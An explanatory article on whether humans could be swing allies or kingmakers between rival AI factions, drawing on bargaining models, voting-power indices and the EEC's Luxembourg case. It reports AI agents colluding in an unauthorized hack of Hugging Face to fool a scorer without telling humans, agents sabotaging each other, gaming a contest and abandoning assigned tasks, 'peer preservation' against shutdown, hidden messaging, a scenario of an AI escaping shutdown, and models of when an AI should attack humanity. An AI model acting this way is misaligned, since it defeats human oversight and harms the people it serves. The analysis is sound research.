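# Humans as swing allies and kingmakers in conflicts among AI factions

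## The question and the terms it needs

Advanced AI systems may form rival groups instead of serving one owner or one goal. If two such groups fought, human support might decide which one won, even if humans were far weaker than either. Some writers on AI think this could protect humanity, while others consider it a false hope. No one has observed this situation, so the arguments draw on models of bargaining and conflict, on history, and on how current AI agents behave.

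Suppose two groups of AI systems hold 49 and 48 percent of the world's economic and military strength, and humans hold the remaining 3. Assume that allies' strengths add up and that the stronger side always wins. If the humans stay out, the first group wins by 49 to 48. If they join the second group, it wins by 51 to 49. The second group therefore needs human help, while the first needs only human neutrality. If the two groups instead held 52 and 45 percent, the humans would still have their 3 percent, but their choice would not affect the outcome, because joining the second group would bring it only to 48.

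Would rival AI factions seek human support? And how long would that support be worth having if AI systems keep taking over the work and the fighting that humans now do?

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether the future holds a single dominant AI or many, gives one reason to take the near-equal case seriously. A leading AI might beat any one competitor but lose to several at once, so the weaker ones have a reason to combine against it. The essay draws on multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which shifting alliances tend to settle into two blocs of almost equal strength. Games are weak evidence because their players can talk instantly and mostly play to win. The essay acknowledges that historical states differed on both counts and describes its analysis as highly speculative.

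### Two kinds of AI faction

An *AI faction* is a group of AI systems that works toward shared goals in rivalry with another such group. It may or may not have human owners, and this makes a large difference.

When firms or states run the AI systems, the rivalry is between those firms or states. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, roughly ten minds decide almost everything. He also said that whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans. That claim does not cover rivalry, in which nobody controls all of them.

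Humans are already inside each of these factions, as engineers, soldiers, shareholders, voters and heads of government, so the people a faction might court are those outside both camps rather than humanity as a whole. An essay from the research group Forethought considers a similar case, in which middle powers such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stand between the United States and China. According to the essay, it is unclear which of the two countries will first develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or which would win the industrial expansion after it. The middle powers' chips, diplomacy and armed forces could therefore matter a good deal. The essay proposes that they help the United States and ask for continued access to the most capable AI in return.

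The other kind of faction consists of AI systems pursuing goals that no owner gave them or would approve. The closest observed case happened in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face through a message board that nobody had authorized. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the board and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were trying to get past a test of hacking skill. AI agents can evidently form a large group without permission, but these all came from one developer and worked on one problem, so the incident was far from a war between two such groups.

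The answers to the two questions differ between these cases because a different party is courting humans in each. A faction with owners may go on treating people well after it stops needing their labour, if its owners care about other people or fear them. Laws, treaties and elections may also still bind those owners. Aydin Mohseni (2026) makes a related point in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, arguing that if AI remains a tool, humans are bargaining with the people who control it, and the outcome depends on how much those people care about everyone else. A faction without owners has no human members who might care about other people or fear them, and it does not share a legal system with humans by default. Unless its goals happen to include human welfare, it will value human support only for how much humans can add to its strength or take away from it.

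Cases can also be mixed. An AI that escaped from its developer and made a deal with a hostile government would have both its own goals and human partners. In any of these cases, humans might split between the AI factions, and the 3 percent in the opening example would then largely cancel out.

### Swing allies, bargaining and dependence

A *swing ally* is a party too weak to win alone whose choice of side changes who wins, such as humans with 3 percent of the total when two AI groups have 49 and 48. A *kingmaker* cannot win itself but can decide which of the others does. The terms largely overlap, but "swing ally" emphasizes joining a side, while a kingmaker may need only to cast a vote or withhold a supply. English writers first used "kingmaker" for Richard Neville, Earl of Warwick, who could not be king himself but helped put Edward IV on the English throne in 1461 and remove him from it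 in 1470.

A member is *pivotal* when it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining, as the humans do when they raise the second AI group from 48 to 51. Whether a member is pivotal depends on its own weight and on which sides the others take. Game theorists use power indices to measure how often a member is pivotal.

Two further terms concern what a weak party can get for its help. The *disagreement point* is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. It is easy to confuse with what each party had before the two ever met, which Mohseni calls the no-interaction baseline. In his model the human disagreement point is

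d = (1 − δ) × b,

where b is human well-being before AI and δ is the fraction of it that humans would lose if talks broke down. Say humans had 100 before AI and a breakdown would cost them 40 percent. Their disagreement point is then 60. An offer of 70 is better than no deal, so they have reason to accept it, and they end up 30 below where they started without anyone having fired a shot. The loss need not come from war either. AI systems that outbid people for land, energy and materials would push the disagreement point down as well.

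*Independence from humans*, or θ (theta), is the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce with no human cooperation. At θ = 0.9, an AI that lost all human help would still produce nine tenths of what it did before. Mohseni uses θ in a simple production rule, where x is the share of all resources that goes to humans and κ (kappa) is the AI's output per unit of resources. As long as x is large enough to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI produces κ(1 − x). Below that threshold it produces only θκ(1 − x). A real withdrawal of human work would presumably reduce output gradually, but the rule isolates the quantity that matters, which is how much an AI loses when humans stop cooperating.

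θ describes dependence in production, whereas the 3 percent in the opening example was a share of total strength in a conflict. A party can have little strength in a conflict and still be important in production. Taiwan's armed forces are small compared with those of the United States or China, but both countries' AI industries have relied on chips made in Taiwan. Conversely, people who are no longer needed in production might still hold weapons, or control a switch, that would matter for a week in a close war.

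### Decisive, paid and safe

A party is decisive if its choice changes who wins. It is rewarded if that choice gets it something it would not otherwise have had. It is safe afterwards if the winner leaves it unharmed once the winner no longer needs its help. Much of the appeal of the swing-ally idea comes from assuming that a decisive party will also be rewarded and safe.

If the second AI group in the opening example meant to kill all humans, while the first would merely ignore them, the humans could still hand victory to the second group. But the first group would know that they never would, so it would not need to offer them anything to stay away from its rival. The Forethought essay applies the same reasoning to the middle powers. Their help might tip the contest between the United States and China, but the United States has little need to offer them access to frontier AI in return unless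 they could credibly turn to China instead. In practice, they would have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which the essay describes as well outside what governments would now consider.

A reward does not guarantee a kingmaker's safety. Edward IV gave Warwick extensive land and offices, and Warwick died in 1471 fighting against him. The middle powers would face a similar risk, because the United States might grant them access while it needed their chips and then change its mind once it had superintelligence. The essay proposes two remedies. Allies could demand the means to disable American data centres if access stopped, and they could press for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. The essay predicts that the middle powers' leverage for such demands will shrink the longer they wait.

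A weak party can also enjoy some safety while being neither decisive nor paid. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, modelled several superintelligences that each dominate a territory and can take whatever the humans there produce. The humans cannot punish theft, but they can move part of their production to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything gets a large haul S at once and only a small amount s in each later period, because people have left. An AI that skims gets a middling amount T in every period. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 for how much the AI values the next period relative to the present one (a separate use of the letter from Mohseni's), it prefers to skim when

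δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, skimming is worthwhile for any AI whose δ is at least one half. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

The humans in this model don't decide wars or get paid, but they keep some of what they produce because they can leave. They lose that option if the AIs collude or if one AI far outgrows the rest. Thompson expects that even then a patient AI would tax people rather than take everything, though he ranks that outcome as worse for humans. Both outcomes assume that people keep producing something the AI wants, and an AI with θ close to 1 might find little worth taking.

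### Who has raised the question

Contributors to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss risks from AI, have argued about conflicts among several AIs since about 2022. The hopeful argument is roughly that AIs with incompatible goals threaten one another as well as humanity, so when one comes close to taking over, the others have a reason to help humans stop it. On this view, humans could survive by playing the AIs off against each other.

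The standard reply is that the AIs would make a deal among themselves. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this holds even if supervisors keep the AIs from communicating, because each could work out how the others reason. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares the situation to a city of sociopaths split into warring factions and nominally governed by a few children. The children may profit from the fighting for a while, but the arrangement is unlikely to last.

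There is little formal work on this question, and it is recent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions that humans might try a balance-of-power strategy among several AGIs (AIs about as capable as people across the board), but leaves it out of the analysis as hard to formalise. Thompson's model has rival AIs and mobile humans but no war between the AIs. Mohseni comes closest to addressing what AIs would offer for human support. In a short extension of his main model, two or more AIs bid for the human population as a working partner, and he derives a ceiling on their offers. That model also has no fight whose outcome human support could change. The AIs bid for what humans produce, whereas a swing ally would be offering the difference between winning and losing.

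The hope that humans could protect themselves by supporting an AI faction depends on five conditions. The factions have to remain rivals instead of settling with each other. Their strengths have to stay close enough for a small human contribution to decide the outcome. Whatever they offer for that contribution has to be worth having. The winner has to keep its promise after the victory. And humans have to go on contributing something of value for as long as they need protection. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, and the conditions were independent, all five would hold about one time in three. They are surely not independent, since a faction that expects to need human help again has more reason to keep its word.

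## Whether AI factions would stay divided or settle without humans

A swing ally is valuable only while the stronger parties are fighting or might fight. Two AI groups with 49 and 48 percent of the world's strength could go to war, and the humans' 3 percent could decide the winner. The two groups could also divide the world roughly in half, and then neither would have to offer humans anything. Which is more likely depends on what the AIs would lose by fighting and whether each could trust the other to respect a division.

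### Reasons to expect division

Some contributors to LessWrong doubt that future wars will set AIs against humans. AI systems will have different goals, as people do, so each side in a war could include both AIs and humans. They also think that differences in values explain little about when wars happen. Parties that want very different things can live together under working institutions, and wars tend to start when those institutions break down.

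If they are right, AI factions may stay divided, but humans will be divided too. To bargain as one bloc, humans would need rival countries to agree not to make separate deals with the AIs, and existing conflicts between those countries make that difficult. A single country might still be a swing ally, but the reward would go to that country rather than to humanity as a whole.

Another argument for division concerns AIs with unlimited goals. Suppose one AI wants to turn all available matter into paperclips and another wants to turn it into pencils. Neither can have everything it wants while the other exists. Each also has to worry about AIs that nobody has built yet, including updated versions of itself whose goals differ slightly from its own. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum turned this worry into a small model. Let P(t) be the chance that an AI attacking at time t would defeat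 humanity, and N(t) the number of comparably strong AIs that exist by then. If all of them have equal chances in the fight that follows, the AI's overall chance of success is

S(t) = P(t) / N(t).

Waiting makes the AI stronger, but it also brings more rivals. Suppose P, its chance of defeating humanity, starts at 1 percent and doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while N, the number of AIs, starts at 1 and grows by half every year. The AI's overall chance is P divided by N. If it attacks immediately, that chance is 1 percent. If it waits a little over six and a half years, it is certain to defeat humanity, but there are about 15 AIs, so its overall chance is about 7 percent. After that only N grows, so it has no reason to keep waiting. A less thorough plan could be better. If the plan never had more than a 50 percent chance against humanity but was ready after three years, the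 AI's overall chance would be about 15 percent.

If the two growth rates are swapped, the overall chance falls from the start, reaching 0.75 percent after one year. The AI's best option is then to attack at once, even if its odds are poor. The model therefore predicts that slowly improving AIs will be the reckless ones, and that humans will see several failed attacks before a serious one.

The AIs could escape this dilemma by pooling what they know, defeating humanity together and fighting each other afterwards. The same contributor used a payoff table for two AIs to argue that such an alliance would be unstable. Each cell lists the first AI's payoff, then the second's.

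| | Second AI attacks | Second AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| First AI attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| First AI waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

If the second AI waits, the first gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If the second AI attacks, the first gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. Attacking is better in both cases, so both AIs attack and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are percentage chances of final victory, the chance that neither AI wins is zero when both wait, 39 percent when one attacks and 60 percent when both do, so humans do best when neither AI trusts the other to wait.

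However, this result depends on a one-point difference in payoffs. If a surprise attack were worth 49 instead of 51, an AI that expected the other to wait would wait too. Both could still attack out of fear, but an assurance from each side might be enough to prevent it. Nobody knows how large the advantage of striking first would be between advanced AIs. The table also limits the AIs to attacking or waiting, so it leaves out the option of dividing the world.

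The other AIs might help humans stop whichever AI is about to take over, but only if defeating humanity would make that AI strong enough to defeat all its rivals as well. Any AI that got close would then meet the same resistance. The AIs would still act against humans who threatened all of them at once, for instance by trying to shut off the electricity grid, but they would tolerate or even help a human attack on any one of them. This resistance only works if the other AIs notice the leader in time and are strong enough together to stop it. It also requires that the leader can't win some of them over by offering a share of its gains.

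### Reasons to expect a settlement

Parties that foresee the losses from a war have a reason to agree on terms beforehand. Suppose AI A would beat AI B 60 percent of the time, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of everything at stake by fighting. On average, war would then leave A with the equivalent of 50 percent and B with 30 percent. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 percent.

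Suppose humans offer to help A, which would raise its chance of winning to 80 percent. Fighting is then worth 70 to A, minus whatever it pays the humans, and only 10 to B. B would accept any division that leaves it more than 10, so A can get up to 90 percent without a war. If the two AIs split what they save by avoiding war about equally, the offer raises A's share from 60 percent to about 80. A's best move is to tell B about the offer but not accept it. The humans then get nothing for changing the outcome, unless they were paid in advance.

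The LessWrong argument that mutually hostile AIs would ally against humans relies on this kind of manoeuvre. Its central claim is that powerful parties talk to each other more often, and understand each other better, than they do the weak party. The AIs would meet many times between any two meetings with the humans, and each time they could use the human offer as a bargaining chip without the humans there to improve it. The argument draws an analogy with European colonial powers, which did sometimes make deals about native peoples without consulting them, although they also fought one another with native allies.

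B could make the humans a better offer, and the two AIs might then compete by raising their offers. But AIs that can agree on how to divide the world can probably also agree not to bid against each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small market in which three to eight AI agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct channel, they still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. These agents were sellers with similar designs, but rival AIs seeking human support would have the same motive to collude, so that they could keep their offers low.

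The website If Anyone Builds It considers whether rewards could keep the factions apart. It compares the situation to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by children, who own a chest of treasure and pay any sociopath who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. The site also argues that collusion is most likely when humans are about to succeed. If humans were close to building a superintelligence that shared their values, the other AIs would be about to lose their last chance at the universe's resources, so they would search especially hard for a way to cooperate.

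This second point is a good objection to using hostile AIs to help humans gain permanent control, because all of those AIs would lose. It is a weaker objection to humans acting as a swing ally, since they would only decide which AI wins, and that threatens only one of them. The point about the chest applies to both plans, because humans can reward an AI only with things it cannot simply take.

Forecasters have also written stories in which AIs make deals of this kind. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading American AI and its Chinese rival build a joint successor whose goals combine theirs. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario written with help from the same group, the AIs compete for human allies before making a deal.

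In the later story, an American AI called Agent-4 has developed goals of its own, and the US President orders its developer to shut it down. It escapes and spreads copies of itself, and for a few weeks it and the United States compete for the support of weaker countries. Agent-4 tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States wants to dominate the world with AI and that hosting Agent-4 would let them keep up. The United States responds by setting aside 15 percent of its AI computing power for countries that let inspectors look for Agent-4 in their data centres, and by giving its closest allies votes on some major decisions about AI. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse the offer and start using Agent-4.

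Agent-4 secretly works with Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI. They estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, so they propose a deal to Elara-3, the AI on the American side. Deep-2 would get half of space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 would manage the last quarter for the United States and its allies, who would also keep the Earth. Elara-3 tells the White House about the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about an arms control treaty but not about the division of space. The Chinese government later falls after Deep-2 abandons it.

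The governments that sided with Agent-4 gave it military power, which it used to get a better deal for itself. Only humans whose own AI cared about them benefited from the division. Elara-3's concern for people also weakened its bargaining position. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably have lost a war, but they got three quarters of space because Elara-3 was unwilling to risk the deaths a war would cause. In the example above, if A would lose 30 from a war instead of 10, the smallest share it would accept falls from 50 percent to 30 percent.

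The story shows how an AI could court humans to get better terms in a settlement with rival AIs that leaves humans out. It is not evidence that AIs would behave this way, since its writers chose each step.

### What a deal between AIs would require

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, accepts that rival AIs might gain from cooperating but doubts that they could manage it. If one AI is much more capable, the weaker one cannot check whether a successor they build together has the goals they agreed on. Combining two sets of goals may also be very hard, because an AI's goals are spread throughout its structure rather than stored in one place where they could be copied. Gatlen gives about a 90 percent chance that the stronger AI would need more than a year to extract its own goals accurately and transfer them, but calls such numbers intuition. During that year, human overseers might become suspicious,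 or somebody might build a more capable AI.

Gatlen suggests that two AIs might prefer a lottery to war. Suppose a war has a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance that the stronger AI wins and a 10 percent chance that the weaker one does. They could instead agree to a random draw that deletes one of them, giving the stronger AI an 80 percent chance of survival and the weaker one 20 percent. Both would double their chances of survival. But the loser would have to go through with its own deletion, and no stronger third party exists to force it to.

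In the 2026 scenario, the AIs deal with this problem by relying on things that inspectors can see. They agree to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Factories then spend most of a year making new chips that can run only one program, a jointly designed AI that enforces the agreement. Human governments sign the treaty, and human inspectors enter the data centres. If real AIs had to settle this way, they would still need human cooperation for about a year after they stopped fighting. Humans who understood this could ask for something in return, but in the story most of them don't know what they are helping to enforce.

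Two AIs can leave humans out if they trust each other more than they trust humans, even if that trust is imperfect. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between AIs and humans. It argues that the two sides are especially likely to misjudge strength and to make promises that neither can rely on, but this does not show whether two AIs would be less prone to these problems.

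People who expect AIs to collude usually assume that advanced AIs will be similar enough to predict one another. They argue that there are fewer ways to think well than to think badly, so very capable AIs will come to reason alike even if different companies built them. Each could then work out what the others would do and cooperate without communicating.

Current AI agents that share a design often make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model on a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the work the same name. But similarity does not always lead to cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy, then betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. An AI that can predict its rival perfectly may predict an attack, and two AIs that reason alike can still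 want different things, in which case they need to agree on who gets what.

Communication is probably the easiest condition to meet. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that even AIs trained separately can already send each other hidden messages. Some engineers reply that AI systems in ordinary use handle one narrow request at a time and keep no memory of the last one, so they would have little opportunity to conspire. That may well limit collusion among AIs that work as tools, but factions strong enough to fight a war would presumably run their own computers and could talk whenever they liked.

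AIs have a harder time knowing whom they are talking to and whether to believe them. During the Hugging Face incident, anyone with access to the agents' message board could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that had published the keys needed to check signatures. They also found one agent that acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proves only who sent a promise, not that the sender will keep it.

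A settlement also depends on whether the AIs can divide what they want. Space is very large, so an AI that makes paperclips and one that makes pencils could each take half of it. Division is much harder when their goals concern the same thing. If one AI wants humans to live and another wants them gone, no border satisfies both. Even a workable division may not last if one AI is growing faster than the other. The slower one can expect to become too weak to defend its half, so it has a reason to attack while it still can. Fast progress in AI would therefore make settlements between AIs less stable, which is when they might look for human help.

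### How current AI agents behave

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents had goals that could not all be met. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each with its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three had to translate the same program, on a fourth machine, into a new programming language. The researchers gave each agent a different language and did not mention the other two agents. They observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

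All the models the researchers tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. Some agents disguised their programs as another agent's, and some locked the others out of the shared machine. The researchers sorted the runs into four groups: those that ended by force, when one agent shut the others out; those that ended by passivity, when all but one gave up; those that ended in a truce that all three accepted; and those that did not end.

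Outcomes differed greatly between models. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached some ending within two hours. In some runs of Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, the truce came only after one agent had won by force, then given up its victory and negotiated.

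Many of the agents that made peace apologised to one another in notes, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. Others settled the matter themselves. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. In one contest, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust.

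The contest worked much like Gatlen's lottery. The program could end up in only one language, so the agents could not divide the prize and instead agreed on a procedure for choosing a winner. The losers accepted the result even though nobody enforced it. This is a warning for factions with human owners, because an AI may settle a conflict on terms its owner never approved. But the losing agents gave up only an assigned task, which is much easier to accept than deletion. All three agents were also copies of one model, and Anthropic may have trained the newer models in ways that make them more willing to compromise. A closer test would use models from different developers and a prize they could divide, and would let a human offer one of them a better deal than its rivals offered.

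The Hugging Face incident was much larger, with roughly 700 attacking agents, and nobody had designed it as an experiment. Wijk and colleagues, from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents separate, each with its own test. Many of the tests were impossible, which gave the agents a common interest in deceiving the automatic scorer.

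Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. The investigators looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most of these agents had several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five were following another agent's assignment. Only 21 showed a wish to help other agents or the group, although agents elsewhere in the incident gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something.

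A search of all the records found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the attack, and none that did. They said that it was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, and some reported the problem to the message board instead. Many agents noted that the attack went beyond their instructions, and at least one refused to take part for ethical reasons, so a belief that the attack was allowed does not explain why they told no human.

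These counts are approximate because the investigators used AI to sort the records and could check only a small part of its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which sorted the records, was also one of the models in the incident. Still, the counts would have to be very wrong to change the overall conclusion that hundreds of agents cooperated for days and almost none turned to people.

That is bad news for anyone who hopes AIs will readily report on one another, but it is weaker evidence about rival factions. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They could all benefit from the same discovery, so they had little to bargain over, and explicit trades between them were rare. No human was competing for their help, and one OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to work with other agents in some situations.

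An experiment from November 2026 gave agents an easy way to report a cheating teammate. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put three copies of a model in a team with a fourth member whose messages the researchers had written. Each agent had a programming task it could not pass honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In a third of the teams, the fourth member said that it had cheated and that everyone did. Each agent finished by writing a report to its user, and the researchers checked whether the report mentioned the cheating teammate. They tested seven models, with 60 agents per model. Half of the teams were also told that a human auditor would read their chat.

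Claude Opus 5.5 reported the teammate in 90.0 percent of cases without an auditor and 96.7 percent with one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 86.7 percent of cases both with and without an auditor. The other five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, did so in 0 to 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, so its result does not measure its willingness to report. The other four usually read the message.

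The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated on their own tasks. Most agents of the other models had cheated, and an agent that has just cheated may have less reason to bring up the subject. Agents in this experiment also had little to lose by reporting. The teammate was a stranger that could not reward silence or retaliate, whereas an AI faction that betrayed another to humans would lose a possible partner and make an enemy.

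Other researchers in 2026 described "peer preservation", in which some AI models try, without being asked, to stop people from shutting down another model. Together with the low reporting rates of several models, this suggests that humans cannot count on AIs to side with them against other AIs. But the Claude models differed too much from the rest in Ozer and colleagues' experiment to support a general rule about how AIs treat one another. Whether an AI tells people what another AI is doing seems to depend a good deal on which company trained it and how, and humans still control that training for now.

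## When a weak third party decides the outcome

If two AI factions stay divided, humans with 2 percent of the world's strength may decide which one wins, or they may make no difference. Game theorists have studied this problem mostly in voting, where a party with few votes can be as powerful as parties with many. Economists have studied it in fights, where the stronger side usually wins. The two approaches give different values for a small share of strength, mainly because a sharp threshold decides a vote, while luck affects who wins a fight.

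### Counting how often a member is pivotal

Suppose three members of a council hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes, and a proposal needs a simple majority. No member can pass a proposal alone, but any two can. The member with 15 percent therefore has as much voting power as the member with 48, as Napel points out in *Voting Power* (2017).

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik turned this idea into a number in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They imagined the members declaring their support for a proposal one at a time, with the most enthusiastic going first. The member who completes the majority is pivotal. If every order of joining is equally likely, a member's power is the share of orders in which it is pivotal:

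Shapley–Shubik index of i = (orderings in which i is pivotal) / n!

Here n is the number of members, and n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 is the number of ways to order them. The order matters because the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic of those whose votes the proposal needs. According to Napel, this is the member the others most need to win over with concessions.

With many members, it is quicker to count coalitions than orderings. Suppose member i turns a losing coalition of s others into a winning one. Those s members can join before i in s! different orders, and the remaining members can join after i in (n − s − 1)! orders. The index is therefore the sum of

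s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

over all the coalitions that i turns from losing to winning.

In 1965 John Banzhaf proposed a measure that ignores the order of joining. He restated it in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), an analysis of American presidential elections. A voter's power is the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that voter could change the result by voting differently. Each such case is a *swing*:

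Banzhaf index of i = (coalitions of the others that i turns from losing to winning) / 2^(n−1)

Each of the n − 1 other members can be in or out of a coalition, which gives 2^(n−1) possible coalitions. Researchers often divide each member's swings by the total for all members, so the results add up to 1. Napel warns that this normalised version is no longer a probability. Lionel Penrose proposed the same measure in 1946, but other researchers had forgotten it by the time Banzhaf reinvented it.

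Suppose AI factions A and B each have 49 percent of the world's strength, humans have 2 percent, and a coalition needs 51 percent to win. The table shows who is pivotal in each of the six possible orders of joining, first for these strengths and then for a slightly different division.

| Order of joining | Pivotal at 49–49–2 | Pivotal at 50–48–2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, humans | B | B |
| A, humans, B | humans | humans |
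| B, A, humans | A | A |
| B, humans, A | humans | A |
| humans, A, B | A | A |
| humans, B, A | B | A |

With a 49–49–2 split, each party is pivotal in two of the six orderings, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of one third. Each party also has two swings out of a possible four, and because all three have the same number, the normalised Banzhaf index is one third too. A mathematics blog post, *Voting power*, gives the same result for three imaginary American states with 49, 49 and 2 electoral votes.

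If one percentage point moves from B to A, A's index rises to two thirds, while B and the humans have one sixth each. The humans can still help A win, but they can no longer make B win, because 48 and 2 add up to only 50. Against A, they can at most join B and produce a deadlock. B is in the same position, although it is 24 times as strong as the humans. The normalised Banzhaf index is slightly higher for the two weaker parties, at one fifth each, with three fifths for A.

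If one more point moves from B to A, the strengths are 51, 47 and 2. A now wins alone, so B and the humans both have an index of zero. The humans' strength stayed at 2 percent, but a shift of two points from B to A reduced their index from one third to zero.

Shapley and Shubik described a similar situation in a footnote about companies with two equally large shareholders and many small ones. The small holders have more power per share than the large ones, which they said suggests that the situation is "highly unstable". At 49–49–2, an AI faction that gained two points from its rival would go from one third of the power to all of it. Each faction would therefore have a strong reason to seek those points by building faster or sabotaging its rival. It could also try to seize whatever gives the humans their 2 percent.

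### More than two factions

Suppose three AI factions have 30 percent each and humans have 10. Any two factions have 60 together and win without help. One faction and the humans have 40 and lose. The humans are never pivotal, so they are a dummy player, even though they are five times as strong as in the first example.

If four factions hold 24.5 percent each and humans hold 2 percent, the humans matter again. Two factions together have 49 percent, which is not enough to win, but adding the humans brings them to 51. Three factions win without the humans. The humans are therefore pivotal only when they join third of the five. They are equally likely to join in any position, so their index is one fifth, the same as each faction's.

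The same reasoning works for any number n of equal factions. If n is even, half of the factions fall just short of a majority, and a small human contribution can complete it. The humans' index is then 1/(n + 1). If n is odd, one camp always has at least one more faction than the other, so humans can tip the balance only if they are stronger than a whole faction. A split or merger among the AIs could therefore suddenly make humans pivotal or irrelevant.

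A weak third party can decide the outcome even when the other factions are unequal. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four districts with 12, 9, 6 and 2 electoral votes. Any two of the three larger districts have a majority, so those three have equal power. The district with 2 votes is a dummy player, meaning its votes never change the result, because even with the largest district it has only 14 of the 29 votes.

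These results assume that factions can combine. If three AI factions with 30 percent each fought separately, 10 percent from humans would raise one of them to 40, making it the strongest. But the other two would then have good reason to join forces, giving them 60 together. Human help is therefore worth a great deal to one faction as long as the other two cannot cooperate.

### Luxembourg's vote

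From 1958 to 1972 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had six members. When their ministers voted in its Council, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision on a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes.

Luxembourg's vote could never change the result under this rule. All the other countries had even numbers of votes, so any group of them had an even total. A group without Luxembourg that fell short of 12 had at most 10 votes, and Luxembourg's single vote could raise that only to 11. Both power indices therefore give it zero. Each of the three large countries was pivotal in about 23 percent of orderings, and Belgium and the Netherlands in 15 percent each.

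Textbooks often use Luxembourg as the standard example of a dummy player, but *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this depends on the rule. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. France, West Germany and Italy had the required 12 votes between them but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could complete a winning coalition by joining them. This was its only swing, and it gave Luxembourg a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/60 rather than zero.

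Luxembourg also had close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had settled their position by majority among themselves and then voted together, their bloc would have had five votes, and Luxembourg could have decided how it voted when the other two disagreed. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* gives each of the three a Shapley–Shubik index of 10 percent under this arrangement. The large countries' indices would not have changed, so Luxembourg's gain would have come entirely from its two partners. A human group too small to matter alone might gain influence by joining a bloc whose other members are willing to share theirs.

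After Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg could decide the outcome of a vote, even though its share of the votes fell to 2 of 58. A decision on a Commission proposal needed 41 votes. The four largest countries had 10 each, according to EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community*, so together they were one vote short, and Luxembourg's votes could give them the majority.

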